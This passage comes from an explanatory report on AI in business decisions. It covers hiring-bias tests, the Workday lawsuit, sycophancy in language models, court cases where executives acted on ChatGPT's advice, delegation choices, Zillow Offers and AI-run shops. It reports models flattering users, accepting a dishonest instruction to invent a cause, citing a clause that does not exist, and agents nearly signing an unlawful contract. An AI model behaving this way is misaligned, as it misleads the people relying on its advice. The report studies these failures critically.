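Researchers look for such preferences by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models this way, using about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a distinctively White name and the other with a distinctively Black name, and decided whether each candidate should get a telephone interview. The researchers also tested 13 of the models for gender preferences in the same way.

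The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured candidates with White names. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name, a difference of 2.12% of all pairs. An earlier experiment with real applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. Every newer model tested either showed no clear racial bias or favoured candidates with Black names. The table shows the difference in acceptance rates, in percentage points, for six of the models.

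| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White names, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear difference | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black names, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black names, 0.37 | No clear difference |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The smallest differences in the table, 0.18 and 0.37 points, could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Among the newer models, a small one from Meta had the largest racial preference, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. A larger Meta model released a few months later had no clear racial preference but favoured women.

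Gao and colleagues suggest that models learned a preference for White and male names from their training text, and that developers overcorrected it at first but have since come closer to neutrality. They did not test this explanation. A preference in either direction is unfair to the people who lose interviews because of it. A gap of one percentage point in interview rates would mean 100 fewer interviews for every 10,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group.

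The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* summarises 2024 research by Bowen, Price and colleagues, who gave language models real loan applications after varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals.

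The hiring test was simpler than real recruitment. The models were given the employer, job title and location but no full job description, and had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. They also judged candidates one at a time, whereas recruiters often ask a model for a ranking. A test that changes only names also cannot detect some kinds of unfairness. If a model marks candidates down for gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill, it will mark down both candidates in a pair equally.

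### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit against Workday may decide how US courts deal with unfair hiring models. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software for work such as recruitment and payroll. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued in 2023. He said employers using the software had rejected him 80 to 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Workday denies the claims and says that its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

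In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the case continue. The applicants now rely on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. According to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants argue that Workday's tools learn from historical hiring data and apply the same screening logic at every employer. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

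Workday lost several rulings in 2026. In June, Lin let most of the claims under California law go ahead, including a claim that the software screens people out through indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

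Lin must next decide who can sue together. The applicants want her to allow nationwide claims over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of people. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to refuse and to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post based on the two filings, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that the three disputed features came from two companies and were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to use them and how to set them up.

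Workday adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or no reply, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections from any employer. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

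### Whether unfairness is easier to find and correct in a model

The argument that errors are easier to measure and correct in a model than in a person also applies to unfairness. The field experiment on human recruiters used about 83,000 fictitious applications, but no single recruiter could have judged enough of them for researchers to measure that person's preferences. Gao and colleagues gave each model 48,048 profiles in the racial test alone, and anyone with access to the same models can repeat the test.

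Developers can also correct a model quickly, and the correction applies to every later case. A company cannot correct its managers' judgement this way. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer of the health-care algorithm to include patients' health in its target as well as their costs, the disparity fell by 84%. However, an unfair model can affect people well beyond one manager's team. If hundreds of employers use it, it could reject the same person at all of them.

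The argument also assumes that somebody can test the model, which the Workday case shows can be hard for outsiders. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own tests for unfair discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants also could not get data about other job-seekers from Workday, because that data belongs to Workday's customers. The data they did obtain contains no ages, according to Workday, so their expert could not analyse age.

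Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests to keep them confidential. This protects a company in court, but it may make the results less useful to its managers and customers, since the judge considered that Workday had not run the tests for business purposes. Many applicants do not know that an employer uses AI, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* think this may explain why there have been so few lawsuits.

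An employer or lender can test its model for unfair treatment more easily than an outsider can, provided it keeps the necessary records. It needs to know which applicants the model scored, what the model recommended and what people then decided, because human reviewers may correct an unfair recommendation or make it worse. It also needs data on applicants' group membership, which it can withhold from the model and use only for testing. Records of later performance or repayment show whether the model's errors fall more heavily on one group, but they exist only for accepted applicants.

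If a supplier built the model, the contract should give the customer the right to run its own tests, because a supplier can say it has tested for unfair discrimination without disclosing the results. The customer also has to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model, since even models from one developer can differ in which applicants they favor. Finding a problem helps applicants only if somebody at the company has the authority to change the model or stop using it.

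## How AI advice bends towards the person who asks

A language model's advice can change with the wording of the question and with what the user seems to want, whereas a hiring model gives an applicant the same score whoever runs it. A sycophantic model, which puts pleasing the user ahead of accuracy, may praise a weak plan because the user wrote it, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. This matters in business because the person asking about a proposal often already favours it.

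### Why training on approval encourages agreement

Developers train language models partly by having people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined such comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

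Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the standard method, a setting called β controls how far the trained model may move from the original. If the model has only two possible answers, one that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the person asking, so the raters' odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. With β at 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.22¹⁰, or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards. Developers also reward accuracy, so the effect in a real product should be smaller.

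In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT noticeably flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had been limiting sycophancy.

A question can also contain its own conclusion. An executive who asks "How do we get out of this contract?" wants methods and has assumed that getting out is possible and worthwhile. Asking "What do we owe under this contract, and what would happen if we broke it?" could produce nearly opposite advice from the same documents. A good lawyer who heard the first question would probably answer the second one first. A language model may do so too, but a user who wants a plan can ask again.

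A board learns very little from a sycophantic adviser's approval. Suppose half the proposals that reach a board are sound, and a model endorses 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. The chance that an endorsed proposal is sound is then 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, barely above the 50% chance before the board consulted the model.

### How models respond to a manager's flawed instructions

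Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested how four AI models respond when a manager's instructions are flawed. They added a flaw to each of three business scenarios. In one, a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide had to achieve "broad market adoption", which the instructions defined as 100 users in the first month. In another, a company had to move half of its customers from bottles to tubes while selling as many bottles as before. In the third, a customer wanted an incident report within 7 days, although the standard review took 30, and the model was instructed to invent a plausible cause.

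| Flaw in the instructions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target far too low for the strategy | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Arithmetically impossible | Noted the flaw but complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Dishonest | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

When asked about the bottles, GPT-5.1 tried to redefine the goals so that the company could meet them, while Gemini recommended asking the leadership for clarification. DeepSeek's answer to the dishonest instruction included a proposal to dismiss an entire night shift "to demonstrate decisive action".

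Because each flaw had only one scenario, the results are weak evidence of which model is best, and developers have since released newer versions of all four. But the flaw that most models accepted is probably the most common in business. The target of 100 users was legal and achievable, and was wrong only because it didn't fit the strategy. Accepting it is also the easiest failure to defend, since a company might have a good reason to start with a small trial.

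Newer models still differ in how much a user's mistaken suggestion affects them. In the tests by Xiao and Yu described earlier, such suggestions greatly reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy but not Claude Opus 5's.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also studied vague instructions. They wrote 30 management scenarios with three ambiguities in each, such as an undefined goal or two conflicting priorities, and had management experts resolve them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave advice on the vague and clarified versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded it. Clarifying all three ambiguities raised the score for keeping to the constraints from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5, but did not significantly change the score for practicality. A director therefore cannot tell from clear, practical-sounding steps whether the advice is based on the actual problem or on a guess about it.

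To check the AI judge, sixteen working managers graded answers to ten scenarios, giving an average of 4.58 compared with the judge's 3.53. The judge may have been too harsh, but if managers are this easily satisfied, their approval is a poor signal for training a model to give good business advice.

### What agreeable advice does to the user

The most relevant experiments on how flattering advice affects judgement concern personal disputes and politics. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Participants who talked to a sycophantic version became more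 convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots affected the political opinions of 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots changed opinions mainly by presenting one-sided facts, much like the summaries discussed earlier, which can mislead even when every sentence is true. Yet participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, so a director's impression that an AI adviser is impartial is weak evidence that it is.

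Neither study covered business decisions, where money and colleagues may restrain people more. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (Harvard Business Review, 2025), describes an experiment that comes closer. More than 300 managers and executives saw a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and forecast what the price would be in a month. About half then discussed their forecasts in small groups without AI, while the others consulted ChatGPT without talking to their colleagues. Everyone then made a final forecast.

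The executives who used ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by an average of about $5, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price to the decimal place, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion groups became less likely to do so. Both groups were too optimistic, but the ChatGPT users' final forecasts were less accurate than their first ones, and the discussion groups' final forecasts were more accurate than their first.

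The result on accuracy is weaker than the result on confidence. The experiment covered one stock over one month, and if Nvidia's price had risen more, the added optimism would have made the forecasts more accurate. The version of ChatGPT was also much older than those of late 2026. The experiment doesn't show that sycophancy caused the optimism. Nvidia's shares had been rising, and ChatGPT may have just extended the trend, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Whatever their skill at forecasting, the discussion groups had the advantage of hearing several independent estimates and being able to see how much these differed, whereas an executive alone with a chatbot hears one answer and may have influenced it.

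### *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*

The best-documented case of a chief executive acting on a chatbot's advice comes from *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, a lawsuit over the sale of a games studio. The judge's opinion (Will, 2026) quotes the advice at length. Will wrote it for the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the largest US company disputes.

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout of up to $250 million, a later payment that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to the maximum at about $150 million. The studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of operations, including release dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for specified causes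 such as gross misconduct or intentional dishonesty.

The studio planned to release the game Subnautica 2 in August 2025. That May, Krafton's finance team forecast that the release would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case. Krafton estimated that the whole studio was worth about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, who had led the acquisition, thought the contract was a bad deal and feared looking like a "pushover".

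On June 2 a colleague, Park, warned Kim in a message that Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed the three for cause and the studio met its sales goal. Park added that a dismissal could bring a lawsuit and damage Krafton's reputation. (Some accounts, including *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger), attribute the warning to Krafton's legal team, but the opinion attributes it to Park.) Kim turned to ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. Kim complained to Park that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around".

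At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal over the earnout or take over the studio. Kim also asked what to do if there was no deal, and ChatGPT generated a strategy for applying pressure. Krafton followed most of it over the next month.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites, without its knowledge, that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
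| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code | Took control of the studio's account on Steam, the main online shop for its games, so that it could not release Subnautica 2 |
| Prepare material for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter of demands and gathered evidence of Cleveland's work on films |

Negotiations stalled, and on July 1 Krafton dismissed Gill and both founders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. After the sellers sued, Krafton dropped that reason and argued that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data.

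On March 16, 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and that its new reasons were pretexts. Krafton had long known about and accepted the founders' smaller roles. The three had downloaded the data to protect the studio's work during the takeover, kept it confidential and returned it. Will reinstated Gill with authority over the release, but not the founders, and extended the earnout period by the 258 days that Gill had been out of the job. Dhanawade and colleagues add that the order barred Krafton from using the studio's board to bypass Gill's authority. Krafton said it disagreed with the ruling, according to Hindustan Times' *This CEO took legal advice from ChatGPT*. Will left damages for a second phase, and news reports in July 2026 said the parties had settled.

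The ChatGPT conversations hurt Krafton in court by strengthening the evidence that its real motive was financial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026). Communications with a lawyer for legal advice are normally confidential, but Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* explains that this protection did not apply because Kim had not obtained the advice through a lawyer. Kim admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs. These included the conversation about cancelling the earnout, so ChatGPT's answer is known only because Kim described it to Park.

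Because of the deletion, nobody can check how Kim worded the question or whether ChatGPT gave further warnings, so it is hard to say how sycophantic it was. In a translated message, Kim wrote that ChatGPT now "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult, so earlier answers may have been more encouraging. The surviving evidence does show that ChatGPT produced a detailed plan when Kim asked for one, even after giving a discouraging answer. The plan included some ordinary precautions, such as consulting outside experts. But ChatGPT also recommended taking away the studio's practical ability to publish. A lawyer who had read the contract should have objected, because it gave the studio's managers control over launches.

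The decision to go ahead shows more about Kim than about AI. Kim disregarded a clear warning from a colleague and a discouraging answer from ChatGPT. Others at Krafton, including its head of strategy and its legal department, helped carry out the plan. An executive this determined might well have found a human adviser to write something similar, though it would probably have taken longer and required explaining the aim to another person.

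### *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*

An Australian case is better evidence of how a question can determine the advice. Lanmar, a Canberra defence consulting firm with about 40 employees, had three directors, Martin Drebber, Peter O'Connor and Drew Landes, who each controlled a third of the shares. In early 2025, while the firm was preparing a bid for a large naval contract, Drebber and O'Connor decided that Landes was not contributing enough. Cole and Cooper, in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, quote the two directors' text messages to each other, which describe Landes as "a complete dud" who "needs to go".

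The two directors asked ChatGPT how to deal with Landes. It generated a document called "HR problem resolution", which set out a staff management procedure and treated Landes as an underperforming employee. One step was to move business opportunities to companies that excluded Landes, which could have breached the directors' duties to Lanmar. The last step was to remove Landes from management and leave a "passive shareholder", so the document treated Landes as an employee even while describing Landes as an owner. Mark Neely (2026) reports in the blog post *AI in the boardroom*, citing the law firm Clayton Utz, that ChatGPT also cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution (its internal rules). Anyone with a copy of the constitution could have checked this in minutes.

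When Drebber and O'Connor presented the plan, Landes replied in writing that he was a director, not a member of staff, according to Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*. They went ahead anyway, and over the following months they hired staff without Landes, excluded him from the naval bid, told the firm's bankers not to speak to him and outvoted him on deferring dividends.

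Landes's company sued. On July 10, 2026, Justice Ashley Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court found that the two had acted oppressively, which in law means treating a shareholder in a commercially unfair way (*In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*). They had shut Landes out of management without making a reasonable offer to buy the shares, and had stopped paying dividends that the owners had expected. Black wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law, and noted that the pair had not taken legal advice. Black also suspected that O'Connor had used ChatGPT to draft a board resolution, because it referred to a director as "he or she" when all three directors were men.

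The court rejected both sides' valuations of the firm and appointed a receiver to sell all its shares. Drebber and O'Connor, who had wanted to run Lanmar without Landes, therefore stood to lose their own shares.

The two directors were already discussing Landes's removal before they consulted ChatGPT, and Lawyerly reports that they relied on its advice only in part. Cole and Cooper therefore seem to go too far in calling the treatment of Landes as an employee the ultimate catalyst for the whole dispute. Black accepted that the directors probably believed Landes was underperforming, but the advice gave them a procedure for the wrong kind of problem. A lawyer would almost certainly have asked what Landes owned and discussed a fair price for the shares, which, as Cole and Cooper point out, might have prevented the finding of oppression.

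### Using AI to argue the opposing case

The same tendency to follow the user's lead makes language models easy to use as critics. Some directors already ask AI to play an activist investor or to argue against every acquisition. There is not yet good evidence that this improves real board decisions, but experiments on simpler tasks are encouraging.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two AI debaters with access to the story argued for opposite answers and quoted passages in support. People who judged the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. However, each question had a correct answer that the debaters could support from the text, whereas the case for an acquisition depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

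In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied groups making decisions with the help of an AI recommendation, a setting closer to a board meeting. In some groups, a language model argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. The researchers found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it, without making the task feel much harder.

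In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), a study of human groups, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than one who only played the part. Directors may dismiss an AI critic's objections because they know it is playing a part. Some participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues considered disagreeing chatbots biased, which suggests the same danger.

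A model instructed to oppose a deal will find objections even to a good one, so the fact that it objects is not evidence against the deal. Its objections can still be useful if someone can check them. A lawyer can check the contract to see whether "the largest customer can cancel if ownership changes", but "integration may prove difficult" applies to almost any acquisition. A board can also have the model argue both sides from the same documents and see which case they support better.

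Users should keep their own preference out of the question. It also helps if someone other than the proposal's sponsor writes the prompt and chooses the documents. Users can also ask from the other party's position. Drebber and O'Connor could have asked what a one-third owner can do when two fellow directors shut him out of the business, and the answer would probably have mentioned oppression. Kim could have asked ChatGPT to draft the sellers' lawsuit, though that might not have changed the decision, since Kim had already ignored Park's warning that Krafton could be sued.

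## Choosing which decisions to hand over, and how far

Companies can delegate a decision to different degrees, from having an algorithm inform people to letting it decide alone. How far they can safely go depends at least as much on the decision as on the algorithm. A crude formula may be perfectly safe for reordering printer paper. Decisions where nobody would notice the algorithm going wrong can be dangerous to delegate even to an excellent model.

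### Six questions about a decision

Bank regulators have published some of the most developed official guidance on relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, advises large banks to match their supervision of a model to how much business depends on its output and how important its purpose is. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also says little about which decisions suit a model. Six questions, based on the evidence on how algorithmic advice succeeds and fails, help with that choice, although no study appears to have tested them as a checklist.

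- Does the decision recur? A model needs past cases to learn from, and the company needs enough future ones to repay the cost of building and testing it.
- Does the company soon learn whether it was right? A retailer knows within weeks that it ordered too many coats, but a lender may wait two years for a borrower to default. A faulty model can go on making the same mistake in the meantime.
- Can people state the goal precisely? A formula can balance lost sales against unsold stock. "Find a leader who will restore morale" is much harder to turn into a target.
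- Do past cases resemble future ones? They may not during a price war, for example.
- Can the company reverse a mistake, and at what cost? The answer should include the cost to other people, such as applicants who never find out why an employer rejected them.
- Would one fault affect every case at once? It can when a single model handles them all. The Federal Reserve also warns banks about data and assumptions that several models share, because an error there could affect all of them together.

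A model is more likely to be accurate, and the company is more likely to be able to prove it, when the decision recurs often, its outcome is known quickly, the goal is clear and conditions are stable. The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the decision can be reversed and whether the same fault could affect many decisions at once. A poor result on either of these last two factors can outweigh good results on all the others.

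### Five decisions

The table gives typical answers for five decisions, with a suggested level of delegation for each.

| | Stock replenishment | Small loans | Hiring shortlist | Acquisition | New chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurs? | Daily | Thousands a year | Often | Rarely | Every few years |
| Outcome known soon? | Within weeks | After months or years | After months, for those hired | After years, if ever | After years |
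| Clear goal? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Past like future? | Usually | Until the economy turns | Mostly | Seldom | Seldom |
| Reversible? | Mostly | Partly | Not for those rejected | Hardly | At great cost |
| One fault hits every case? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Level of delegation | Decides alone | Decides unless a person objects | Recommends | Informs | Informs |

A retailer can let a model order stock by itself because a wrong order for one product costs little and soon shows up in the sales figures. The retailer should still cap the size of each order, since one fault in the model could affect every product. It should also have a person order new products, because the model has no past sales data for them.

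A lender has plenty of past loans and a clear goal, but defaults happen too late to give prompt warning of a faulty model. If the lender waits a day before paying out, a loan officer can hold back a batch when, for example, approvals for one type of business suddenly double. Applicants whom the model refuses should be able to ask for a person to review their case.

Hiring is the most debatable of the five. Formulas predict job performance better than expert judgement does, which is a reason to let the model do more than recommend candidates, and recruiters who ignore it whenever they like will lose some of that advantage. But the employer cannot check how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Until it has at least tested the model for unfair discrimination, it seems best to limit the model to recommendations.

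For an acquisition, AI can forecast the answers to narrow questions, search documents and produce arguments against the deal, but the board has no series of similar past deals with which to check a recommendation. AI also still struggles with the groundwork. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on November 2, 2026. One task was set in a mock deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model had to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored 0% on the finance and legal tasks. The tasks were hard and had an eight-hour limit, so a model that failed them could still be useful for simpler work. Scores may also have risen since. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first later that month.

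Boards choosing a chief executive have even fewer past cases to learn from. Erel and colleagues could train their algorithm on thousands of director appointments, but a company might appoint three chief executives in twenty years, each in different circumstances. Much of the work is agreeing on what the company needs, and directors who skip that discussion will find it hard to judge any candidate. An algorithm can still suggest candidates the directors would not have thought of.

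An algorithm's authority can vary within one type of decision. A lender might let its model decide alone on loans below $2,000 but only make recommendations on larger ones, then raise the limit as repayments come in.

### What slow detection costs

The gain from a more accurate model can depend mostly on how quickly somebody notices when it stops being accurate. Suppose a company makes 10,000 similar decisions a year and loses $1,000 on each mistake. People get 12% of the decisions wrong, which costs $1.2 million a year. A model gets 9% wrong, which costs $900,000, so using it saves $300,000 a year.

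Now add a 5% chance each year that conditions change and the model errs on 60% of cases until someone notices. That is 51 percentage points above its usual error rate, or 5,100 extra mistakes over a full year. If *t* is the time to notice, in years, then:

expected yearly cost = 0.05 × 10,000 × (0.60 − 0.09) × $1,000 × *t* = $255,000 × *t*

| Time to notice | Loss if conditions change | Expected yearly cost | Remaining gain |
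|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $425,000 | $21,250 | $278,750 |
| Three months | $1,275,000 | $63,750 | $236,250 |
| One year | $5,100,000 | $255,000 | $45,000 |

If the company detects the model's failure in three months, it keeps most of its gain. If detection takes a year, it keeps only 15%, and after about 14 months the gain is gone. The calculation assumes that the company fixes the model as soon as it notices the failure, and that people would have continued to make errors in 12% of cases. A change large enough to break the model would probably confuse people as well, which would make the comparison more favorable to the model.

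The averages also don't show how bad a single year can be. If people's mistakes are independent of one another, their yearly cost will almost always fall within $100,000 of $1.2 million. The model's bad year costs an extra $5.1 million, or 17 years of savings. A company that could not survive that loss should limit how many decisions it delegates to the model, even though the model is cheaper on average.

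Twenty decisions with known outcomes are enough to detect the change, because a working model would get about two wrong and the broken one about twelve. The delay comes from waiting for outcomes, or from not assigning anyone to check them, which ongoing monitoring is meant to fix.

### Zillow Offers

Since 2006, the American property website Zillow has published the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate, which was designed to inform visitors to its website, as its initial cash offer for some homes, subject to an inspection.

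A price estimate that is good enough to inform people can lose money when a company uses it as a bid. Suppose a model values identical-looking homes at $300,000 each, when half are worth $280,000 and half $320,000. The model is right on average, but if owners know what their homes are worth, only those with $280,000 homes will accept, and the buyer will overpay by $20,000 each time. This is one reason the Federal Reserve's guidance recommends extra analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original use.

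Zillow also needed a forecast, because it would not sell a home until months after agreeing on the purchase price. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, a business news site, the company said it had to predict prices three to six months ahead and aimed to keep its returns within 2% either way. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In October it paused new purchases, blaming a shortage of workers and builders, and two weeks later it announced that it was leaving the home-buying business, Fortune (2021) reported.

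In its results for the quarter, Zillow (2021) cut the value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying division lost $422 million before tax, and Zillow expected to lose another $240–265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to take over. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. For the whole of 2021, the division lost $881 million, according to Grice of the trade publication RISMedia.

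Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which he said far exceeded what the company had anticipated. The pandemic had frozen the housing market and then sent prices up at an unprecedented rate, so the forecasts did face unfamiliar conditions. But the company seems to have had an earlier warning in its own figures. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the same letter as saying that returns swung by about 12 percentage points between the second quarter and the fourth, when the company expected a loss of 5–7%. The second-quarter return must therefore have been a profit of around 6%, three times the top of the intended range. The forecasts were already badly wrong by then, but because the error made money, a board that investigates a model only after losses would have missed it.

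Management's choices probably turned a forecasting error into a disaster. Managers decided to expand so quickly with a range of 2%, in a market where prices could move much further before a home was sold. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that they had also pushed offers above what the pricing model suggested, to catch up with a rival, Opendoor. Shareholders later made similar allegations in a lawsuit. If they are right, some of the overpayment was not the model's error. The public explanation comes largely from Zillow itself, so the losses cannot be divided precisely between the forecasts and the people who relied on them.

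Buying homes looks like a good decision to delegate on most of the six questions. The decision recurs thousands of times, the goal is clear and the outcome is known within months. But the same forecast affected every purchase Zillow made, and the company could undo its mistakes only by selling thousands of homes at a loss.

### Businesses run by AI agents

Some experimenters have gone further and handed an AI agent an entire business. In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent was good at finding suppliers and refused harmful orders, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks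 that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes at a loss, and gave discounts to many customers who asked. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

For a second phase, the experimenters used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared and lists the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. Adding an AI "chief executive" to supervise the agent did not help much. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of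 its weaknesses, so a company should not count one as an independent check on the other. Both were also ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, a kind of contract US law has banned since 1958, until an employee stepped in. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. It gave the agent $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the purpose as a stress test of the technology rather than a serious bid for profit. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a little over $60,000 was left after five months, and the shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what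 the AI had cost to run. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500. Many new shops lose money at first, and nobody ran a similar one under a human manager for comparison. But some of Luna's decisions were plainly poor, such as charging $48 for a book with a regular price of $25. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the agent also approved every request for time off, even when that forced the shop to close.

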